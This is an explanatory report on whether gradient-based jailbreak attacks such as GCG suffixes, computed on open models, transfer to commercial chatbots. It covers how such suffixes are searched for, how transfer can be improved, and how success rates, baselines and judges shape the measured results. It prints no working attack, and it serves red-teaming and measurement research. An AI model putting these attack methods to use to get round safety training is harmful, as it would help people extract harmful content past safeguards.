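# Do white-box attacks on aligned models transfer to production systems, and what does the gap mean for red-teaming?

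## What are white-box attacks, transfer and attack success?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, so that it can continue almost any text, and then train it further to be helpful and to turn down requests for harmful material. In this field, "alignment" often means only that second step, which is much narrower than its meaning elsewhere. An aligned chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions normally replies that it cannot help, which is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway.

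People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance by wrapping the request in a story. Others come from a computer search. In a white-box attack, a researcher who has the model's weights uses calculus to guide that search. Some companies publish their models' weights, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model. An attacker without a commercial model's weights can still compute an attack on an open model, called the source model or surrogate, and then try the same input on the commercial model, called the target. If the input works on the target, the attack has transferred.

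White-box attacks often don't transfer to production systems. They tend to work very well on the model they were developed on and much worse on commercial chatbots. Providers and auditors have to decide what to conclude from this gap when they red-team a system, which means attacking it on behalf of the people responsible for it. A production system usually adds hidden instructions, filters, account monitoring and frequent updates to the model. But much of the confusion starts earlier, with what the attacker could see and what the experimenter counted as a success.

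### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study that broke twelve published defences, distinguishes three levels of access. At the white-box level, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to each part of the input would change some quantity in the output.

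At the middle level, the attacker sends text and gets back the probabilities the model gave to candidate next tokens, or the raw scores behind them (logits). The attacker has no gradients but can still see whether a change of wording made a compliant answer slightly more likely, even while the model keeps refusing. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text. A refusal looks the same whether the attack narrowly missed or never came close, so the attacker has much less information to guide the search.

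Attacks at the two lower levels are black-box attacks. Transfer involves both white-box and black-box access, because the attacker has full access to the source model but needs only a text box to attack the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) therefore includes transferred white-box attacks in a comparison of black-box methods.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known white-box method for language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the harmful request as it stands and adds an adversarial suffix, a computed string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The search needs a number to push down, and GCG uses this one:

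loss = −log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix)

The "agreeable opening" is a short phrase in which the model accepts the request and restates it. The model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole phrase. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 6.9 for a probability of 0.001 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

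The attack targets the opening of a reply rather than the harmful answer itself because a request has many possible answers, and any single one would be an arbitrary target that worked only for that request. Zou and colleagues also found that a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. Targeting the first word alone was not enough, because a suffix can get the model to start with a cheerful word by changing the subject.

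Optimizing a suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1% but can only replace a token with a different one. A suffix of 20 tokens, with tens of thousands of alternatives in each position, allows several hundred thousand single-token swaps, too many to test at every step. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how each swap would change the loss, all at once. GCG uses these estimates only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on a random sample from it, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues put the total at 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or about a quarter of a million queries for one short suffix.

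Zou and colleagues looked for a universal attack, a single suffix that works on many requests, by searching for one that lowered the sum of the losses over 25 requests. They then tested it on 100 requests not used in the search. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with seven billion weights, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method, also reached 98% on Vicuna-7B but only 35% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The losses can also be summed across several source models, and suffixes made that way also worked on commercial chatbots, though success rates varied widely.

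These figures don't show that GCG is reliable. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still described gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommended searching over readable text. So when GCG fails on a model whose weights the tester has, the search may have missed an attack that works, and the failure is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Where transfer was first seen

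Transfer was observed in image classifiers before modern chatbots existed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed a very slight change to each image of a handwritten digit that made a given network misread it. The altered images always fooled the network they were made for. On other networks they produced error rates from 2% to 87.1%, the highest between two simple linear classifiers that differed in one training setting.

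The lower error rates need to be compared with each classifier's errors on unaltered images. Images altered for one of the deeper networks produced 21.1% errors on a heavily constrained linear classifier, but this isn't evidence of transfer because that classifier misread 21.2% of the unaltered images. Transfer also depended on the size of the changes. When two networks had learned from separate halves of the data, attacks on the first produced 5.9% errors on the second. Enlarging the same changes by roughly two thirds raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of that size produced under 3%.

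In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples work because networks behave in a largely linear way, multiplying many inputs by weights and adding up the results. Tiny changes to several hundred pixels, each in the harmful direction, can therefore add up to a large change in the output. Their fast gradient sign method makes these changes in a single step, moving each pixel up or down by a small fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. The direction of the change matters most, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one often causes errors in another. They did not think this explained every shared mistake.

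Papernot, Jha and colleagues soon tried this on systems whose internals they could not see. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they sent inputs to hosted image classifiers, trained a local substitute on the labels that came back and attacked the substitute. The service MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The attackers did not need to know what kind of model they faced. Amazon's turned out to use logistic regression, a much simpler technique than a deep network, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reports the same kind of attack on the Amazon and Google services.

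Universal attacks also have a forerunner in image classification. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint pattern for each network that changed its label for most photographs. The pattern computed for VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5%. The pattern for GoogLeNet fooled its own network on a similar share (78.9%) but the other networks on only 39.2% to 46.2%. How much an attack's success rate drops on transfer therefore depends on the source network as well as the target.

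Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many directions of attack two networks share. For one pair of digit classifiers, they found on average 44 independent directions that worked on the source, of which about 25 also worked on the target. For another pair, of a different design, the numbers were 15 and 2. They also constructed a task on which no attacks transferred from a linear model to a quadratic one, which shows that a model can be vulnerable to direct attack and still resist attacks developed on another model.

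### Two gaps

Because of that possibility, two subtractions have to stay apart:

- The source-target gap is the attack's success rate on its source model minus the success rate of the same attack on the target.
- The access gap is the success rate of the best white-box attack on the target itself minus the success rate of attacks transferred to it.

Anyone with an open model and an account at the provider can measure the first. Measuring the second requires the target's weights, so only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can do this for a commercial model. The public therefore doesn't know the second for most commercial models.

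Goodfellow and colleagues report enough to calculate both the source-target gap and the access gap. Their ordinary digit-recognition network misread 89.4% of images attacked using its own gradients. They then trained a hardened network of the same kind on attacked images, and it misread 19.6% of images attacked using the ordinary network's gradients. The source-target gap is therefore about 70 points. That gap alone doesn't show whether the hardened network was more robust or just had different weak spots. Attacks using the hardened network's own gradients produced only 17.9% errors, so it was more robust, at least to this attack. The access gap is about minus 2 points.

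A negative access gap means that the white-box attack was poor, because anyone who holds the weights can also use the transferred inputs, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the transferred one. Tramèr and colleagues describe how a negative gap can arise. Some defences damage the gradients but barely move the model's decision boundaries ("gradient masking"), so the direct attack fails while an attack from an undefended model still succeeds. Gradient search is unreliable on language models even without such defences, so any measured access gap is best read as a minimum of the true gap.

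### What counts as a success rate

Both gaps are differences between attack success rates (ASR), and an ASR is less simple than its name suggests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it normally gives the share of harmful requests for which the attacker got what they wanted, which is a different thing from the share of attacks that worked. The two come apart as soon as there is more than one try per request. Luo and Han write out three versions in common use:

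- Mean over tries: with D requests and N tries at each, count all successful tries and divide by D × N.
- Any success in N tries: count the requests for which at least one of the N tries worked, and divide by D.
- Any success across several attacks: the same, except that the tries are different attacks, for example different suffixes.

Under the last two versions, the rate can only rise with more tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request that gets through 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting through at least once in 90 tries, and a 98% chance in 392 tries.

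Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. Zou and colleagues also mixed their rules, but to a lesser degree. They took a single answer from the ChatGPT and Claude models but counted an attack on Google's PaLM-2 as successful if any of eight answers complied.

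Budgets can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that keeps rewording the request and one that buries it in nested fiction. Rewording led by 64% to 32% when it could draw up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack got one. With at most five answers each, rewording fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. (The change also left rewording with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain all of it.)

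The source-target gap can also change with the number of tries, even when the attack and both models stay the same. Suppose an attack works on 80% of tries at the source and 10% at the target, and that all tries are independent. The gap is 70 points with one try, 59 with five and 12 with twenty, because the source's chance of at least one success is already near 100% by five tries while the target's keeps rising.

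### Subtracting the baseline

Some requests get a harmful answer without any attack. The share that do is the baseline rate, and the attack's effect is the increase over that rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that runs shared tests, measures this increase by putting each request to a system first plainly and then in jailbreak form. Its headline measure, the Resilience Gap, is the difference between the two rates of unsafe answers. Across eight open-weight systems, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. One possible reason is that a system recognises the jailbreak format and refuses regardless of the request inside.

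Subtracting the success rate of plain requests from that of an attack is fair only if the plain requests get as many tries as the attack. In Luo and Han's tests, plain requests to Vicuna succeeded for 58% of goals within 5 tries, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80, so an attack that scores 95% on Vicuna with 80 tries does worse than repeating the plain request. On Claude Sonnet 4, going from 5 to 80 tries raised the baseline only from 5% to 9%. Giving plain requests too few tries therefore inflates attack results far more on some models than on others, which distorts the measured gap between two models. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat by sampling 50 answers to each plain request at a very random setting. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had reached 0.88, though under a slightly different judge.

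A high baseline can also mean that the requests were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected one published test set and found that its "harmful" items included a question about how to use adult dating apps. They also found that only one of ten items under political activities clearly broke the provider's policy.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Experiments produce thousands of answers, and people rarely read them all. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) argues that a success rate, whether 95% or 3%, is meaningless unless you know what judged the answers.

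The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) checks for 30 phrases and requires at least ten characters of text. This rule takes little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same answer, but it cannot distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one. Content judges, usually language models, assess the request and the answer together. StrongREJECT, for instance, gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is.

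Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with string matching and with a content judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by string matching and 2.7% of the time by the content judge. Much of the difference came from answers that only translated the request back into English, as 31 of 50 sampled Vicuna answers did. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 90% to 34% with the same change of judge.

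Subtracting the baseline as well makes even the order of the models uncertain. As scored by the content judge, GCG succeeded 34% of the time on Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2, but plain requests already succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2. The attack therefore added 10 points on Vicuna and 18 on Llama 2, the supposedly tougher model. With 50 requests per model, that 8-point gap is a difference of four requests, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

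Content judges agree with human readers more often than keyword judges do. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge agreed with three experts on 62% of answers and counted 53.2% of the harmless ones as successful attacks, while a GPT-4 judge agreed on 92% and counted 4.8%. Mu (2026) tested six content judges against the same human labels in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Of these, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate, StrongREJECT was 89.5% accurate, and JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, was 92.3% accurate.

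Content judges can also undercount jailbreaks. The three-judge panel behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. A low ASR from such a panel is partly a result of missed jailbreaks.

Such errors shrink the measured gap between source and target. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured success rate as t × a + f × (1 − a), where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If t and f are the same for source and target, subtracting the two rates gives a measured gap of (t − f) times the true gap. With the keyword judge's error rates above, t − f is about 0.34, so a true gap of 60 points would appear as 20. With the GPT-4 judge's error rates, it would appear as 49.

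That assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models, which it often will not. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other. A source-target gap compares two different models, so it is always exposed to this problem, and a tester should check the judge against human readers on both.

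### One set of answers, several gaps

This invented example compares the choices. A tester computes five suffixes on a source model and adds each to the same 100 harmful requests. The source and target models each answer every combination once, giving 500 answers per model. As a baseline, the tester also sends each request without a suffix five times to each model. All the figures come from these same answers, counted in different ways. The baselines are in brackets and use the same counting rule as the figures they accompany.

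| How the tester counts | Source | Target | Source-target gap | Gap after subtracting baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over five suffixes, content judge | 80% (20%) | 10% (2%) | 70 points | 52 points |
| Any of five suffixes, content judge | 96% (45%) | 40% (5%) | 56 points | 16 points |
| Mean over five suffixes, string matching | 90% (30%) | 30% (5%) | 60 points | 35 points |
| Any of five suffixes, string matching | 100% (60%) | 85% (15%) | 15 points | −30 points |

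The first row suggests that the attack hardly transfers. The last row, computed from the same answers, suggests that it transfers almost completely and, after subtracting the success rate of plain tries, that it even has a larger effect on the target than on the source. Part of the difference arises because the string matcher counts the target's evasive and garbled answers as successes. The rest arises because five plain tries already reach 60% on the source, so the attack can add at most 40 points there.

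String matching is hard to defend now that better judges exist. The choice between the two content-judge rows depends on the question. The mean describes how well a typical suffix transfers, while any-of-five is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve. A provider should worry about the 40% in the any-of-five row, even though the gap in that row is large.

None of the four rows measures the access gap, so the outsider's table would be the same whether the gap was small or large. Suppose the target's provider runs a white-box attack on its own weights and counts successes as in the first row. If the attack succeeds 15% of the time, the access gap is 5 points, and the outsider's 10% was a fair estimate of the model's vulnerability. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the gap is 85 points, and the model is highly vulnerable to anyone who gets the weights.

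## What did the first transfer attacks on commercial chatbots show?

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on small open chatbots and tried them on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies' models gave some harmful answers, but the success rate ranged from 2% to 87% across models. In 2024, a second group tried the same kind of suffix on a wider range of open models, and it usually failed. The results differ mostly because the two groups attacked different models.

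### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran GCG three times on the same 25 harmful requests. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B as source models and differed only in their random seed. The third also used two models from Guanaco, another family of open chatbots. From each run they kept the suffix with the lowest loss, added it to 388 requests that the search had not used, and sent the resulting prompts to five commercial models.

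| Target | Plain request | Vicuna suffix (better of two) | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes works. Three come from the searches, and the fourth is a longer one that joins them. The paper's introduction gives a different figure for these attacks, up to 84% success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The figures in the table above come from the paper's results table, the only place that breaks them down by suffix.

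GCG's white-box success rates were 98% on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate of a single Vicuna suffix on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was therefore about 64 points below the Vicuna-7B rate, and on Claude 2 it was 98 points below, at zero. These gaps are rough because the 98% comes from a suffix computed on Vicuna-7B alone.

Trying all four suffixes closes most of the gap for GPT-3.5 and much less of it for GPT-4. Repeating the plain requests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have done little, because the experimenters had turned off random sampling, so the same request would usually get the same answer. PaLM-2 is harder to compare because it gave eight answers per suffix, or up to 32 per request in the last column.

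No single suffix worked best on every model. The one computed with Guanaco did much better than the Vicuna suffixes on Claude 1 and slightly worse on GPT-4. The long joined suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often responded with a request for clarification.

The table's low 2.1% success rate for Claude 2 applies only to these suffixes when nobody adapts them. Zou and colleagues got a harmful answer out of Claude 2 by playing a word game with it before using the suffix, but they report this as an anecdote and give no success rate. They were more systematic with GPT-3.5. One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed, and nearly all of them then worked.

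Zou and colleagues also conjectured that OpenAI's models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. This made Vicuna partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. If they were right, GPT-4 and Claude 2 may have looked more robust than GPT-3.5 mainly because Vicuna resembled them less. They proposed testing this by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. The conjecture doesn't explain some results in the table, such as the jump in attack success on Claude 1 when Guanaco was added to the source models. But that jump was measured with only one suffix, and the success rates of suffixes from near-identical searches can differ by tens of percentage points.

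### Later measurements on similar targets

The 2023 figures may be inflated because Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) found that this rule wrongly counted 23% of the answers that human annotators considered harmless as successes. Some of the successes on GPT-4 were therefore probably evasive or garbled answers.

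Many of the 388 held-out test requests must also have been similar to one another. They come from AdvBench, a set of about 500 requests that Zou and colleagues wrote, and *HarmBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and models, counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it. Some of the test requests were probably also similar to the 25 used in the search. Researchers still use the same 388 requests to measure transfer, including in *SlotGCG* (2026).

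HarmBench used a new set of requests and a content judge, and it also measured how often plain requests succeeded. On its standard requests, transferred GCG suffixes gave these results:

| Target | Plain request | Transferred suffix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 45.6% | 29.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0% | 55.8% | 20.8 points |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 points |
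| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0% | 21.0% | 14.0 points |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 9.5 points |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 points |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 4.1 points |

GPT-3.5 is still the easiest target and Claude 2 the hardest, but the effect on GPT-4 is much smaller than in 2023. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* found a similar pattern with a different content judge. Suffixes that had worked on Vicuna-13B succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, 4% on a newer GPT-4, 4% on Gemini Pro, and never on two Claude models or Llama-2-7B-Chat. The transfer to GPT-3.5 was therefore large. The evidence also supports some transfer to GPT-4, but 46.9% is a poor guide to what other testers would have found a few months later.

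### Longer searches can transfer worse

Zou and colleagues found that searching longer for a suffix makes it transfer better to other models at first, but then worse.

This looks like overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does worse on new data. Here the source model corresponds to the training data. Early token swaps probably introduce features that many chatbots respond to, such as fragments of instructions about how to start an answer. Later swaps can lower the loss further by exploiting peculiarities of the source model, possibly at the expense of those shared features.

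The attacker cannot tell when transfer peaks from the source model alone, because the loss there does not show when transfer begins to fall. To find the peak, the attacker has to test intermediate suffixes on the target or on a third model. A tester who sends only the final suffix may measure less transfer than the same search could have achieved.

*AmpleGCG* (2024) reports that even on the source model, the suffix with the lowest loss often fails, and that the usual procedure discards successful suffixes found during the same search.

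In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided the 500 search steps usually taken from one starting point among several. They ran ten searches of 30 steps each, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. They also chose suffixes partly by performance on the hardest requests, not by average loss alone. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model, average success across seven target models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, and success on GPT-3.5 rose from 43.3% to 80.5%.

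The new suffixes also succeeded more often on the source model, where the rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, so the result isn't clean evidence of overfitting. It does show that transfer rates, like white-box success rates, depend heavily on how well the attacker searched for suffixes.

### A replication with more targets

Meade, Patel and Reddy made the most thorough check of the 2023 claims in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) and its journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, computed three suffixes for each combination, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They judged the responses with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They reported the increase in attack success rate over the baseline, counting any decrease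 as zero.

Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimisation for safety, which uses comparisons between answers to make a model more likely to give the answer that a human or another model preferred. These six were two Llama-2 chat models, two Gemma models from Google and two versions of Starling. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

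The suffixes sometimes transferred to the fine-tuned models, mainly MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. The average change was close to zero on all six preference-optimised models. The test favoured the attacker, because Meade and colleagues evaluated the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the search and set negative changes to zero, which can only raise the average.

Using a preference-optimised source model did not improve transfer. Suffixes computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, even though the models are from the same family. Part of the reason is that the suffixes often had little effect even on their source model. On Llama-2-13B-Chat itself, the average change was only 4 points, and two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers. BEAST and AutoDAN, two attacks that search without gradients, also transferred poorly from Vicuna models.

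### How both papers can be right

Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests, a stricter judge and longer searches, which averaged about 1,730 steps compared with 500 in the original. Given the overfitting curve, the longer searches alone might have reduced transfer.

Meade and colleagues therefore repeated part of the original experiment with Zou and colleagues' settings: 25 random AdvBench requests, 500 steps, the refusal-phrase judge, 388 held-out requests and the best of three suffixes. The results were similar to the original ones on Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the same suffixes did not transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues had named that model among their targets but, as Meade and colleagues point out, reported no transfer figure for it.

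The choice of targets therefore best explains the disagreement. The original numbers hold for the original open models, most of which were easy to attack, but it was a mistake to expect similar numbers on models with much stronger safety training. The repeat included only one of the six preference-optimised models, so longer searches may still have reduced transfer to some of the others.

The two papers also summarise their results differently. Zou and colleagues often reported the result for the best suffix, or counted a request as broken if any suffix worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over suffixes. When Meade and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat directly, for example, their best suffix worked on 59.7% of held-out requests, but the average over three was 38.0%. They claim that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, but they explicitly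 do not rule out that such suffixes exist.

### Does preference optimisation make the difference?

Meade and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models can look safe when tested with plain harmful requests without being robust to attacks. In their clearest example, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the resulting model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But 100 steps of GCG raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned model and did not raise it at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

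*AnchorRep* (2026) similarly reports that GCG run directly on Llama-3-8B succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 77% on Mistral. It attributes the gap to Meta's preference training of Llama-3, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

Other comparisons count against preference optimisation as the explanation:

- Meade and colleagues trained a small model with 1.3 billion weights twice on the same data, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. GCG broke both versions about equally fast and equally often. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly.
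- Starling-7B is OpenChat 3.5 with preference training added, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In HarmBench, transferred suffixes succeeded on 75.0% of standard requests with Starling and 79.1% with a version of OpenChat 3.5. Plain requests succeeded more often on Starling (65.0%) than on OpenChat (50.5%).
- Zephyr-7B also went through DPO, but its developers used it to make the model more helpful and did not train it to avoid harmful answers. It complied with 83.0% of plain requests.

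The Starling figures are hard to reconcile with those of Meade and colleagues, who got no harmful answers from Starling to plain AdvBench requests. One likely reason is that they gave Starling the system message written for Llama-2, a hidden instruction that tells the model at length to avoid harmful content. They gave the same message to OpenChat, the fine-tuned model they singled out for resisting transfer. The message may therefore have protected both models, in which case the Starling results are weak evidence about preference optimisation.

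Without Starling, the case rests mainly on Llama-2 and Gemma. Llama-2's developers used preference optimisation, but they also red-teamed the model manually over several rounds and trained it on the results. The common factor among the resistant models may be the amount and quality of their safety training. Meade and colleagues also allow for this, and name data and scale as other possible factors.

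Suffixes also transferred to GPT-3.5, even though OpenAI had trained it with human preferences. Meade and colleagues reproduced that result and found little transfer to GPT-4, but they declined to draw conclusions from either model because OpenAI could have patched its models against these suffixes without telling anyone, and outsiders did not know what filters or hidden instructions the models ran with. A patch was a realistic possibility, since Zou and colleagues had sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and wrote that their examples would probably stop working.

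## How well do transferred text attacks work on recent commercial models?

Suffixes computed on small open models now do little against most recent commercial chatbots, and on some they work no better than the request alone. Several papers from 2026 still report success rates above 50%, but mostly against old models or the small, cheap versions of new ones. The attacks also often combine the computed text with other wording that partly works on its own.

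### A comparison with equal budgets

The CASCADE study gives the clearest recent figures because it holds the number of tries constant. Luo and Han took 100 harmful requests from the public JBB-Behaviors set and tried each one 15 times with each transferred attack and 15 times as a plain request. They counted a request as broken if the HarmBench judge classified any of the 15 answers as harmful. They switched off reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem before answering.

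For GCG, they used two suffixes published by its inventors and computed three more, one on Vicuna-7B and two on Llama-2-7B. They also tested three relatives of GCG: AmpleGCG, a model that writes suffixes; DSN, which also tries to suppress refusals; and I-GCG, a refinement of the original search. They put a fifth attack, "Adaptive", in the same category. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

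| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 19 | 26 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| I-GCG | 91 | 3 | 8 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |

GCG raised the attack success rate over plain requests by 35 points on Llama 2, 8 points on GPT-4o and none on Claude Sonnet 4. Its success rate was 100% on Vicuna and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4, but Vicuna is a poor reference point because plain requests already succeeded 83% of the time.

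The results on Claude Sonnet 4 don't show that a suffix makes the model safer. With 100 requests, the 2 successes with a suffix are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, and the 5 successes without one are compatible with a rate from about 1.6% to 11%. If the suffixes had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 44% of the time. The data rule out a large effect, and none of the four suffix methods succeeded more often than the plain request. Luo and Han also suspect that some of the requests no longer violate the providers' current policies, in which case part of the 5% baseline isn't a safety failure.

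The result for GPT-4o is less clear. A difference as large as 15 against 7 would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Three of the four suffix methods reached roughly twice the baseline, which makes a small real effect more likely, but these comparisons aren't independent because they use the same requests and the same baseline measurement.

The judge adds further uncertainty. Its labels matched Luo and Han's own on 82% of a sample of answers from undefended models, and they had deliberately included many doubtful cases. When an attack has only two successes, one or two wrong labels change the result.

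### The Adaptive attack

The Adaptive attack broke 44% of requests on Claude Sonnet 4 within 15 tries, far more than any of the suffixes. Much of this came from repetition, since a single try succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for a plain request. If every request had been equally easy to break, 15 tries at 11.9% would have broken about 85% of them, so the attack must have worked repeatedly on some requests and rarely or never on others.

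It is also doubtful whether this is a transferred white-box attack. According to the study's appendix, Luo and Han took one template and one suffix from the inventors' public code. The appendix does not name the model used to compute the suffix. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes the method as a random search for a suffix inside a long hand-written template. Such a search uses the model's output probabilities and doesn't need gradients.

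Luo and Han report no test of the template without the suffix, so the contribution of each part is unknown. A follow-up on newer models suggests that the template matters a great deal. On 200 HarmBench requests, Adaptive, which uses the template, succeeded on 74% with GPT-5.4-mini and 96% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DSN, which uses computed suffixes and no such template, succeeded on 2% and 28.5%. This evidence is indirect because the suffixes also differ, and the follow-up gives no rates for plain requests. Even with the template, Adaptive succeeded on only 9% of requests with GPT-4o and 2% with Llama 2.

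Whatever its cause, the 44% is a bad result for Anthropic, Claude's developer, because anyone could have copied the prompt from a public repository. But it is weak evidence that suffixes computed with gradients transfer to Claude.

### Suffixes on newer models

Other studies also find that suffixes do little against newer models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31.3% of the time on GPT-4.1, compared with 16.3% for plain requests. On GPT-5, neither succeeded.

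The same paper introduces an attack that writes fluent text guided by Vicuna-7B, with a success rate of 18.7% on GPT-5. This was the best of four settings that varied how many tokens the search adds at a time. Adding one token at a time gave only 1.7%. The settings were compared on GPT-5 itself, so an attacker without access to it could expect a somewhat lower rate than 18.7%. The experiments also ran through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked some attempts, so these rates measure the model and filter together.

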